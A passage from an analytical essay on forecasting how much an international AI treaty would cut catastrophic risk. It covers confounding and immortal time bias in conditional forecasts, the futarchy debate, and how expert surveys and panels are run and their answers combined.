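Good relations between great powers bias the comparison in the opposite direction, in the treaty's favor, because they make a treaty easier to conclude and a war less likely. Suppose a treaty has no effect on risk. Relations are equally likely to be good or bad, and the risk of catastrophe is 3% if they are good and 9% if they are bad. Governments conclude a treaty in half of the futures with good relations and in a tenth of those with bad ones. The conditional forecasts are then 4% with a treaty and 6.9% without, so the treaty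 appears to remove almost three percentage points of risk, even though both interventional forecasts are 6%.

Competent governments have a similar effect, because they can both negotiate a treaty and regulate AI well at home. AI that is easy to monitor, for instance because it needs huge data centres, also has this effect. Inspectors can then check compliance with a treaty, and national regulators can enforce their own rules without one. A frightening accident has an effect more like that of fast progress, because it suggests that the technology is more dangerous than people thought.

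Both kinds of confounder are likely to matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, experts saw a US–China deal as the most likely route to a binding agreement, and a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. A treaty that follows better relations between the two countries would be evidence of lower risk, whatever the treaty itself does, while one that follows a disaster would be evidence of higher risk. It's hard to say in advance which would affect a panel's conditional forecast more, so a government can't correct the figure by always adjusting it in the same direction.

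The outcome can also cause the treaty. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise, the weather becomes frightening and voters demand the treaty, so emissions are higher in the futures with a treaty. A question about AI has the same problem if its dates allow the treaty to come after the catastrophe. Suppose forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2077, given a treaty signed by 2077. If AI kills a billion people in 2040 and the survivors sign a treaty in 2042, that future counts as a catastrophe with a treaty.

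### Treaties that arrive late

A treaty that takes force in year 20 usually presupposes twenty years without a catastrophe. Those years then look safe because of the treaty, even though it did not yet exist. With an annual hazard of 0.3%, the fifty-year risk is 13.9%. In futures that reach year 20 and then get a completely useless treaty, only thirty dangerous years remain, and the risk is 1 − 0.997^30, or 8.6%. The later a useless treaty starts, the better it looks:

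| Year in which a useless treaty starts | Fifty-year risk in futures that reach that year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 11.3% |
| 20 | 8.6% |
| 40 | 3.0% |

The bias grows if the comparison group consists of futures without a treaty. Suppose governments sign a treaty in half of the futures that reach year 20 without a catastrophe, and in none of the others. All the catastrophes of the first twenty years then fall in the no-treaty group, which raises its fifty-year risk to 18.7%. The useless treaty now appears to cut the risk by more than half. Medical researchers call this mistake immortal time bias. Patients who receive a transplant have survived the wait for it, so they would outlive other patients on average even if the operation did nothing.

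The forecaster can avoid this error by starting both forecasts on the same date. The forecaster takes the futures that have reached year 20 without a catastrophe and estimates the risk over the next thirty years with and without the treaty. For the useless treaty, both figures are 8.6%. The model questions start both cases on 1 January 2028.

To estimate how much a later treaty would reduce its fifty-year risk, a government has to include the risk from the years before the treaty. Suppose a treaty in year 20 halves the annual hazard from 0.3% to 0.15%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all fifty years is then 0.997^20 × 0.9985^30, or 90%, so the treaty cuts the risk from 13.9% to 10%. The conditional forecast, which leaves out the first twenty years, would be 4.4%.

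### What an overall forecast already contains

Most surveys mention no treaty, so a respondent's overall figure is a weighted average over futures with and without one. If someone puts the overall risk at 5%, the chance of a treaty at 30% and the effect of a treaty at a halving of the risk, her no-treaty figure p0 satisfies

0.7 × p0 + 0.3 × 0.5 × p0 = 5%.

The left side is 0.85 × p0, so p0 is about 5.9%, and the risk with a treaty is about 2.9%. In general, if p is the overall forecast, q is the chance of a treaty, and r is the share of the risk that a treaty removes, then p0 = p / (1 − qr). A government that mistook the 5% for the no-treaty risk would estimate the treaty's benefit at 2.5 percentage points, but the respondent's beliefs imply 2.9.

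In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie (2025) observe that this figure allows for the possibility of international coordination, so the risk without coordination is presumably higher. They use 10% for that risk in *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology for checking how people use AI chips.

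Mixing alone could turn 5% into 10% only if qr were 0.5. A treaty would have to be certain and halve the risk, or have an even chance of happening and eliminate it. Few respondents can have believed either. Aarne and Petrie give two further reasons for the difference. The researchers probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war brought on by competition over AI, and the study concerns only futures where states worry enough to want an agreement. This restriction also selects on a confounder. In the fast-and-slow example, it would mean looking mostly at fast futures, where the no-treaty risk is 10% instead of 6%.

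The choice makes little difference to their own conclusion. They model whether a country that has joined an agreement would break it, assuming it values winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country gains by cheating only if its chance of winning exceeds 74%. At a 5% risk, the threshold is 70%. In the government's inequality, by contrast, doubling p0 doubles the benefit of a treaty that halves the risk.

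The formula for p0 also assumes that treaties are as likely in dangerous futures as in safe ones. In the fast-and-slow example, where the overall risk is 4.5% and there is a 32.5% chance of a treaty that halves the risk, the formula gives a no-treaty risk of 5.3%, but the correct interventional figure is 6%. The formula is also unreliable for a panel's median, because the member with the median overall forecast may have unusual views about treaties. With the model questions, each member gives the two probabilities directly, which avoids both problems.

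### The dispute over conditional markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 19 cents suggests a probability of about 19%. A conditional market refunds everyone's money unless a stated condition comes true. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters and politicians decide what outcomes they want and the government uses conditional markets to choose policies. Under futarchy, traders in one market would price the risk of an AI catastrophe if a treaty takes effect, traders in another would price it if no treaty does, and the government would choose the option with the lower price.

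Critics answer that the prices can only show conditional probabilities. In 2022, a play-money market gave an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Dynomight calculated a 5.4% chance without a no-fly zone from the site's other prices, which gave a 6% overall chance of nuclear use and a 5% chance of a declaration. Clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft might explain the difference. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than traders had supposed, and aggressive leaders might also have sent tanks.

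*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a blog post from 2015, gives an example with no hidden information. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and in none of them does the winner of a US presidential election affect whether North Korea attacks. Yet the probability of an attack is 1/3 given that one candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does, because North Korea's leader may fall from power before the election, and his survival is associated with both the result and the attack. If the winner were instead set by intervention, the probability would be 2/7 for either candidate. A reader commented that the discrepancy disappears once traders know whether the leader has fallen. If he has survived, the probability of an attack is 1/2 whoever wins, and if he has fallen, it is zero.

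Hanson's defence depends on this timing. He argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack. That happens when traders set a price, someone then learns something new, and the decision-maker acts on it. Hanson had already described the problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, and judged it uncommon. He would avoid it by letting insiders trade, announcing a decision just before making it, or letting the market decide.

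Dynomight devised a thought experiment to show that letting the market make the decision doesn't help, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, turned it into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which kind coin B is. When trading closes, the coin with the higher price is flipped, and each of its contracts pays $1 if it lands heads. Traders in the other coin get their money back.

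Coin A is one percentage point more likely than coin B to land heads, but the price of coin B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. The traders were behaving sensibly, because a contract that either pays a dollar or returns its price is worth close to a dollar. If coin B turns out to be all heads, its price stays high, it is flipped and the contract pays out. If it turns out to be all tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead and the holder of a coin B contract gets a refund.

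Dynomight acknowledged that by the time the market closed, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were right. He therefore proposed a second version, in which each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the truth about coin B comes out, so the market is as likely to close before the revelation as after it. Until one of these things happens, a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, against 60 cents for coin A. If the market closes first, coin B is chosen even though it is the worse coin.

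In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that the prices are badly biased in both versions and that it would be a mistake to base decisions on them. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after the prices are set but before the decision is made, and thinks real markets can avoid this. If nobody knows when the decision will be made, he would run a new market just before each time it could be, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins.

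The Manifold newsletter also calls the coin market contrived, because its designers knew the exact odds and scheduled the revelation. In a second experiment it reports, traders used conditional markets to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a human opponent 4–3. This is very weak evidence, since a player choosing at random would win half of such matches, and the newsletter expresses doubt that the test was meaningful.

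Hanson's conditions are plausible for a board of directors that sets a date to vote on its chief executive, but they fit a treaty badly. Governments will learn much about AI between a forecast today and a signature in 2035, some of it from secret intelligence, and they will act on what they learn. Officials who have that intelligence are unlikely to trade on it. Signature, ratification and entry into force may be years apart, so there is no single decision before which to run a final market, and no government will promise to follow a market's forecast. The critics' objection therefore holds for treaties.

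### Remedies for a treaty forecast

Fixing the treaty's date in advance removes the survival bias and prevents later catastrophes from causing the treaty, but it leaves confounders that act before the date. In Dynomight's example, traders bet on a company's share price in two years, on condition that it fires its chief executive within a month. The price can't cause the firing, but the company's new owner may hate the executive enough to fire him and then ruin the business out of spite. Likewise, if the treaty in the fast-and-slow example had to start on 1 January 2028, the conditional forecasts would still be 4.7% and 4.4%, as long as progress before that date had frightened the governments.

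A panel can also forecast the risk separately for each level of the confounder, here the speed of AI progress. Suppose members put the risk at 5% with a treaty and 10% without one if progress is fast, and at 1% and 2% if it is slow. If they consider fast and slow progress equally likely, the panel's staff can average these answers to get interventional forecasts of 3% with a treaty and 6% without one. Members don't have to imagine an intervention, and their separate answers show at which speed they expect the treaty to matter most.

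Adjusting for confounders requires many questions. Three confounders with two levels each make eight combinations, and each combination needs a forecast with a treaty and one without. At three horizons, that makes 48 probabilities, plus the probability of each combination. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* adds that experts may disagree about which confounders matter, or change their minds while the questions are open. A panel can probably handle only one or two important confounders, such as the pace of AI and relations between Washington and Beijing.

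Each confounder must also describe the world before the treaty starts. If "fast progress" meant fast progress up to 2050, the question would hold fixed what the treaty is supposed to change. Members would compare a treaty that had failed to slow AI with no treaty, and their estimate would miss most of the benefit.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a way around the list of confounders in *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column. Traders would predict what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In his example, an oil discovery helps both the economy and one party's chances of election. The other party's policies would add three percentage points to growth, but ordinary conditional markets show a gap of only 1.4 points. By the eve of the election, everyone knows whether oil has been found, so the prices differ by three points either way, and traders who predict that gap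 today will also arrive at three points.

The method also works for the fast-and-slow example. Just before a treaty decision, the forecasts with and without a treaty would be 5% and 10% if progress had been fast, and 1% and 2% if it had been slow. Averaging across the two scenarios gives forecasts today of 3% with a treaty and 6% without. Alexander admits that factors still hidden from forecasters at that point can distort the result, and for a treaty these would include whatever governments know from their spies. A panel can use the idea by asking members what forecasts they would expect to give in December 2027, after two more years of news, with and without a treaty.

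Hanson has also proposed markets in which bets count only if a vote is nearly tied, so that chance largely decides the result. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and a world in which 67 of 100 senators vote for it should otherwise be much like one in which 66 do. But a treaty that passes narrowly is more likely to lose its funding or its American membership later, so its effect may differ from that of a popular treaty. China would hold no comparable vote.

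Real randomisation would solve the problem completely. If a coin toss decides whether a policy goes ahead, nothing else can influence the choice, so the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal. Randomisation also gives experts a reason to be honest. An expert who is paid only for the accuracy of her forecast about the option the government chooses might exaggerate the danger of the option she understands least, so that the government picks the other one. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) recounts Othman and Sandholm's 2010 proof that no payment scheme prevents such misreporting when the decision-maker simply follows the forecasts. In 2014, Chen and colleagues showed that experts again do best by being honest if every option has some chance of being chosen and the payments grow as that chance shrinks.

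*Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to deciding which published studies scientists should repeat. If a study has a one-in-ten chance of selection, winning bets on it pay ten times as much. The method suits laboratories because repeating the wrong study wastes little. The losses are greater for larger decisions, because the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out.

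No treaty allows a lottery to decide whether it is adopted. A government would have to let the lottery cancel an agreement it had spent years negotiating with eighty other countries, or force it into one it thought harmful. Hanson's less demanding version, which randomly rejects 5% of the changes a government would otherwise have made, ensures good estimates only for the case without the change. Even after a real lottery, the forecasters would wait fifty years to be paid, and nobody could ever check the forecast for the case the lottery didn't select.

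That leaves interventional wording, which costs almost nothing. A panel doesn't need a real coin toss if its members can imagine one, so the model questions could include this sentence:

> Imagine that on 31 December 2027 a coin toss decides whether the treaty enters into force the next day, whatever governments would otherwise have done.

Members may still treat the treaty as evidence about other conditions in the world. The panel can check for this by also asking them for ordinary conditional forecasts. A member who gives the same figures both times either sees no confounders or has missed the difference between the two questions, and an interviewer can find out which.

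In some futures, the imaginary coin imposes a treaty on governments that despise each other and would cheat from the first day, so the average effect across all futures may be smaller than the effect where a treaty is politically possible. A government with a finished text and willing partners should therefore estimate the effect only in futures where all the main parties are ready to join before the coin is tossed. The futures with and without the treaty then have the same mixture of fear and trust that leads governments to conclude one. In the fast-and-slow example, the 1,300 futures where governments conclude a treaty would have a 9.4% risk without it and a 4.7% risk with it. The treaty also halves the risk in these futures, but it removes 4.7 percentage points instead of three.

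## Choosing a panel and combining its judgments

To answer the model questions, a panel member has to judge how dangerous unrestricted AI would be, whether countries would obey a treaty, and how much danger would remain if they did. No profession prepares people for all three judgments.

### Whom to ask

AI researchers know what current systems can do and which technical problems their developers haven't solved, but much of the forecast depends on matters outside their field, such as whether China would admit inspectors to a data centre. AI Impacts, which surveys these researchers, acknowledges in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that they may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical factors.

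Which researchers a panel invites also matters. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

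People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares surveys of company researchers who work on long-term AI with surveys of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Most of those specialists believe in God, but that doesn't show that most philosophers do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Such optimism could lower their estimates of risk, but it could also raise them, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also expect it to become very dangerous.

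Treaty and verification specialists know why states cheat, how inspectors find hidden sites and how long ratification takes. Most have no special knowledge of AI, and few have a checkable forecasting record. Forecasters have also consulted them much less. As late as October 2026, Verman and Karlen described a survey of national security practitioners about AI as the first of its kind (*IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*).

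Superforecasters have the forecasting record the other two groups lack, but only on short-run questions, and they usually know less than specialists about both AI and treaties. They sometimes expect faster AI progress than the experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

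A panel can use all three groups by dividing some of the work among them. Suppose AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 3% if countries obey the treaty and 10% if an important party cheats. If the researchers guess that the chance of full compliance is 90%, the overall risk is 3.7%. If verification specialists think the chance is only 60%, the same technical judgments give an overall risk of 5.8%. This calculation can mislead because countries may be most tempted to cheat when AI is advancing fastest. Members should therefore see the specialists' estimate and the reasons for it, then give a complete forecast of their own.

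### One-off surveys

The simplest procedure is a one-off survey, in which respondents don't confer and the organisers combine their answers. AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and separately about extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The respondent numbers below are from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

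| Survey year | Respondents | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question |

AI Impacts conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. On the general question, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

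That doubling makes the change in opinion look larger than it was, because people tend to answer in round numbers. A median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents become more worried. If only two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, fewer than half would have answered 10% or more, and the median would have been below 10%.

The survey also shows that a person's risk estimate poorly predicts which policy they prefer. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about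 misinformation.

### Who responds

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the survey exaggerates how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly suggested that the 2023 survey may be biased towards alarm. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, one critic proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them more, perhaps $100 each, so that a larger share would reply.

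Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how large the bias could be. He started from the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the bias would be serious, but they would still make up 25% of the field, because 25 people responding at double the rate make up 40% of the replies when the other 75 respond at the normal rate.

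AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey, gives several reasons to think the bias is small:

- The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction.
- Only 10.3% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many AI safety specialists could have taken part.
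- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about those effects gave the same 5% median as the whole group.

The last result is the best evidence that worried specialists did not produce the median. It also weakens the survey as a forecast, because the lowest category included people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject, and their guesses about extinction deserve little weight. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that paying some respondents much more than $50 would help to measure any remaining bias. It also found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond but gave higher risks, so some of the bias lowers the survey's risk estimates.

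Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Interviews can't easily make up for this. The nonprofit Palisade Research has released interviews with 12 current and former employees of three such companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. But Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and says the group isn't representative.

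AI Impacts asks for one overall probability, which limits its survey's usefulness for a treaty decision more than response bias does. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, too little time to read a draft treaty and consider whether countries would obey it. Such a survey is more useful for checking a panel. If the panel's no-treaty forecasts are all far above or below those of the wider field, the organisers should find out whether they invited an unusual group.

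### Delphi rounds

A Delphi study lets people reconsider their forecasts after reading the group's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in late 2025 with experts from 37 countries. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* points out that anonymity limits the pressure to conform. A junior researcher can contradict a famous one without either knowing who the other is.

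It doesn't remove that pressure completely. A member who answered 30% and learns that the group's median is 5% may lower her answer only because she dislikes being an outlier. The organisers can circulate arguments before numbers, and should keep everyone's first answers. If the spread narrows but members can't name an argument that moved them, the new agreement is weak evidence that the answer has improved.

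### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A persuasion tournament adds teamwork and rewards. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two groups. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

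Since nobody could wait until 2100 to pay the winners, the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, which means that it graded participants on how well they predicted the forecasts of another skilled group. It also gave prizes for written explanations that helped other people forecast better. The median probabilities for AI-caused disasters by 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
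|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction was eight times as high. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the experts expected about a quarter of catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about a fifth. The groups disagreed much more about how likely a catastrophe was. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and rewards for persuading each other.

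Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought that two weeks of discussion achieved most of what nearly three months did, and that 59 questions left too little time for the main disagreements. Another participant estimated that only a third of his group joined the discussion. These are a few people's recollections, and others had better experiences, but a treaty panel should probably discuss fewer questions.

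The selection of participants may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier risk estimates, four of which were 5%. A reader of the results suspected that seeing this list had moved the experts' answers towards 5%. The superforecasters saw the same list and gave far lower estimates, so the list can't be the full explanation. Still, a panel should collect its members' first answers before showing them anyone else's.

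### An adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. They agree on definitions, restate each other's arguments until the other side accepts the summary, and look for evidence that would change their minds. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

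The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, and were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, fewer than a million people remain for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

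Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the simplest explanations of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other's case well. They also agreed that powerful AI is probably coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Near-term events explained little of the disagreement. The best early indicator the groups found would be expected to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the groups by only 1.2 points.

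The two sides disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived: how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%.

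These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many less intelligent species died out after humans arrived. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue in several steps, because there is no precedent. Another agreed that this probably explained the difference, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to be an exception.

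The reply is somewhat persuasive, since the sceptics had ample opportunity to raise their forecasts to 1% or 2% and didn't. But their track records come from short-run questions, where assuming slow change usually works. Neither side's experience shows which starting point suits a technology that may have no close precedent.

Each side's risk estimate also limits how much it could expect from a treaty. Even a perfect treaty could remove at most 0.12 percentage points of existential risk by the median sceptic's estimate, compared with 20 points by the median concerned participant's. The sceptics' figure is not negligible, because a 0.12% chance of losing nearly everyone alive is equivalent to an expected loss of about 10 million lives. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

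Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to greater attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so they were already counting on some government response. An adversarial collaboration on treaties should ask both sides to estimate the risk with and without a treaty, to show whether they disagree about the danger or about what governments would do.

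### Median, mean and pooled odds

When a panel splits into two camps, its median depends heavily on how many people from each camp are invited. Suppose a panel has 12 sceptics and 11 concerned experts, and every sceptic gives a lower forecast than every concerned expert. The median is then the highest sceptic's forecast. If the organisers replace one sceptic with another concerned expert, the median becomes the lowest concerned expert's forecast, which could be many times higher. The mean would move much less. When a panel is divided, the organisers should report each camp's forecasts as well as the combined figure.

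They should also report the spread, because the median doesn't show it. The median in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was 10%, but Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more.

A third method, besides the median and the mean, is to pool odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The organisers multiply the n members' odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability:

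pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p).

Forecasts of 1%, 10% and 40% correspond to odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 2/3. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the cube root of their product, is about 0.091, giving a pooled probability of 8.3%. The median forecast is 10% and the mean is 17%.

Pooling odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Someone who says 0.001% is much more confident that there won't be a catastrophe than someone who says 1%, but this difference hardly affects the mean. If the lowest of the three forecasts fell from 1% to 0.001%, the mean would fall only from 17% to 16.7% and the median wouldn't change, but the pooled probability would fall from 8.3% to 0.9%. If that member answered zero, the pooled probability would be zero whatever the others thought. This makes the method risky for AI catastrophe, where people's smallest answers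 may depend on whether they are asked for percentages or odds.

The method used to combine forecasts can decide whether a treaty looks worthwhile. If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.12%, another puts it at 20%, and both think a treaty would halve it, the mean falls by five percentage points, from about 10% to 5%. With pooled odds, the risk falls by less than one point, from 1.7% to 0.8%.

If the government considers each panel member equally likely to be right, the mean is the natural choice for its inequality. Its own probability is then the average of theirs, and it can multiply the average reduction in probability by the loss from a catastrophe. If it trusts some members more than others, it should use a weighted mean and publish the weights.

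Organisers who collect forecasts for several dates may also want the risk for a year they didn't ask about, such as 2045. They can draw a curve through each member's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve judgement calls in AI Impacts' work on AI timelines. The organisers should decide how to fit and combine the curves before they see the forecasts.

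### Why each expert must judge both cases

Subtracting one median from another can exaggerate a treaty's benefit, and it can also hide the benefit completely. In this invented panel, expert B thinks the treaty would slightly increase the risk, perhaps by driving research into secret laboratories:

| Expert | No treaty | With treaty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| B | 10% | 12% | −2 points |
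| C | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Mean | 17% | 7.5% | 9.5 points |

The treaty lowers the experts' forecasts by a mean of 9.5 percentage points and a median of 0.5, and almost all of the mean comes from expert C. The median forecast is 10% both with and without the treaty, so a government that saw only those medians would conclude that the treaty does nothing. The government should read C's reasons closely before relying on the 9.5, and also B's, which might reveal a flaw in the treaty that its drafters could fix.

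Matching each expert's two answers is necessary when someone skips a question. If every expert answers both questions, the mean reduction equals the difference between the two means. But if C gives a no-treaty forecast and then leaves, the mean no-treaty forecast is still 17% while the mean with-treaty forecast is 6.25%. The treaty then appears to remove 10.75 points of risk, although the two experts who answered both questions expect it to add 0.75 points on average.

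Asking separate groups about the two cases has a similar problem, because one group may by chance include more of the worried people. Suppose individual forecasts typically lie about 20 percentage points from the mean. Each group would then need about 800 people to bring the typical error in the estimated reduction down to one point. That is 1,600 people altogether, slightly more than AI Impacts analysed in its latest survey. If each person answers both questions and the individual reductions typically lie about five points from their mean, 25 people are enough. Each expert should therefore judge both cases, and the organisers should calculate each expert's reduction before combining the results.

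The drawback is that a person who sees both questions can guess the organisers are looking for a difference. She may feel that identical answers would look lazy, or that a long treaty must have some effect. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated all 24 risks lower in the scenario with mitigations, according to IDM. The mitigations may well reduce every risk, but experts who merely felt they ought to show an improvement would have produced the same pattern.

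The organisers can take several easy precautions. They can state in the instructions that "no effect" and "more dangerous" are both acceptable answers, and ask members to explain how the treaty would change the risk before giving a number. Since half the panel sees the with-treaty case first, the organisers can also compare the two halves' first answers, which members gave before they knew there would be a second case. With 60 members, though, the typical error in that comparison would be about five points, so the comparison would reveal only a very large distortion.

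For a more sensitive test, the organisers add a dummy treaty as a third case, in which the same countries commit only to an annual conference on AI. Panel members may reasonably expect a small benefit from regular talks. But if they credit the conference with reducing risk by three percentage points and the real treaty with four, most of the real treaty's apparent benefit probably comes from how they answer such questions, and the organisers should interview them before reporting any figure.

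## What past treaties show about effects and durability

To judge how much an AI treaty would lower the risk, panel members have to guess whether countries will obey it, how long it will last and whether anyone will cheat in secret. Earlier treaties are the only record they can start from. Researchers have evaluated many of them, though few resemble an agreement between the United States and China to stop building something.

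### What 224 evaluations found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined evaluations of many kinds of treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They reviewed 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

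The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Chance alone would rarely produce a Z-statistic above about 2. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no statistically significant effect in the intended direction.

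Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that child labour rose under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

The result for security treaties, the group an AI treaty would belong to, is less discouraging than it looks, because a Z-statistic doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a treaty cuts a danger by 40% and the standard error is 30 percentage points, Z is only 1.3, which counts as insignificant. A 2% cut with a standard error of half a point gives a Z of 4. Security treaties often concern rare events in a few countries, where standard errors are large. The review also covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the arms agreements between Washington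 and Moscow, the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

Outside trade and finance, the team compared treaties with and without four kinds of mechanism: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with larger effects. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement means a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific sanction. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that it planned the enforcement comparison before it had the results, so it did not choose the comparison for its result. However, governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

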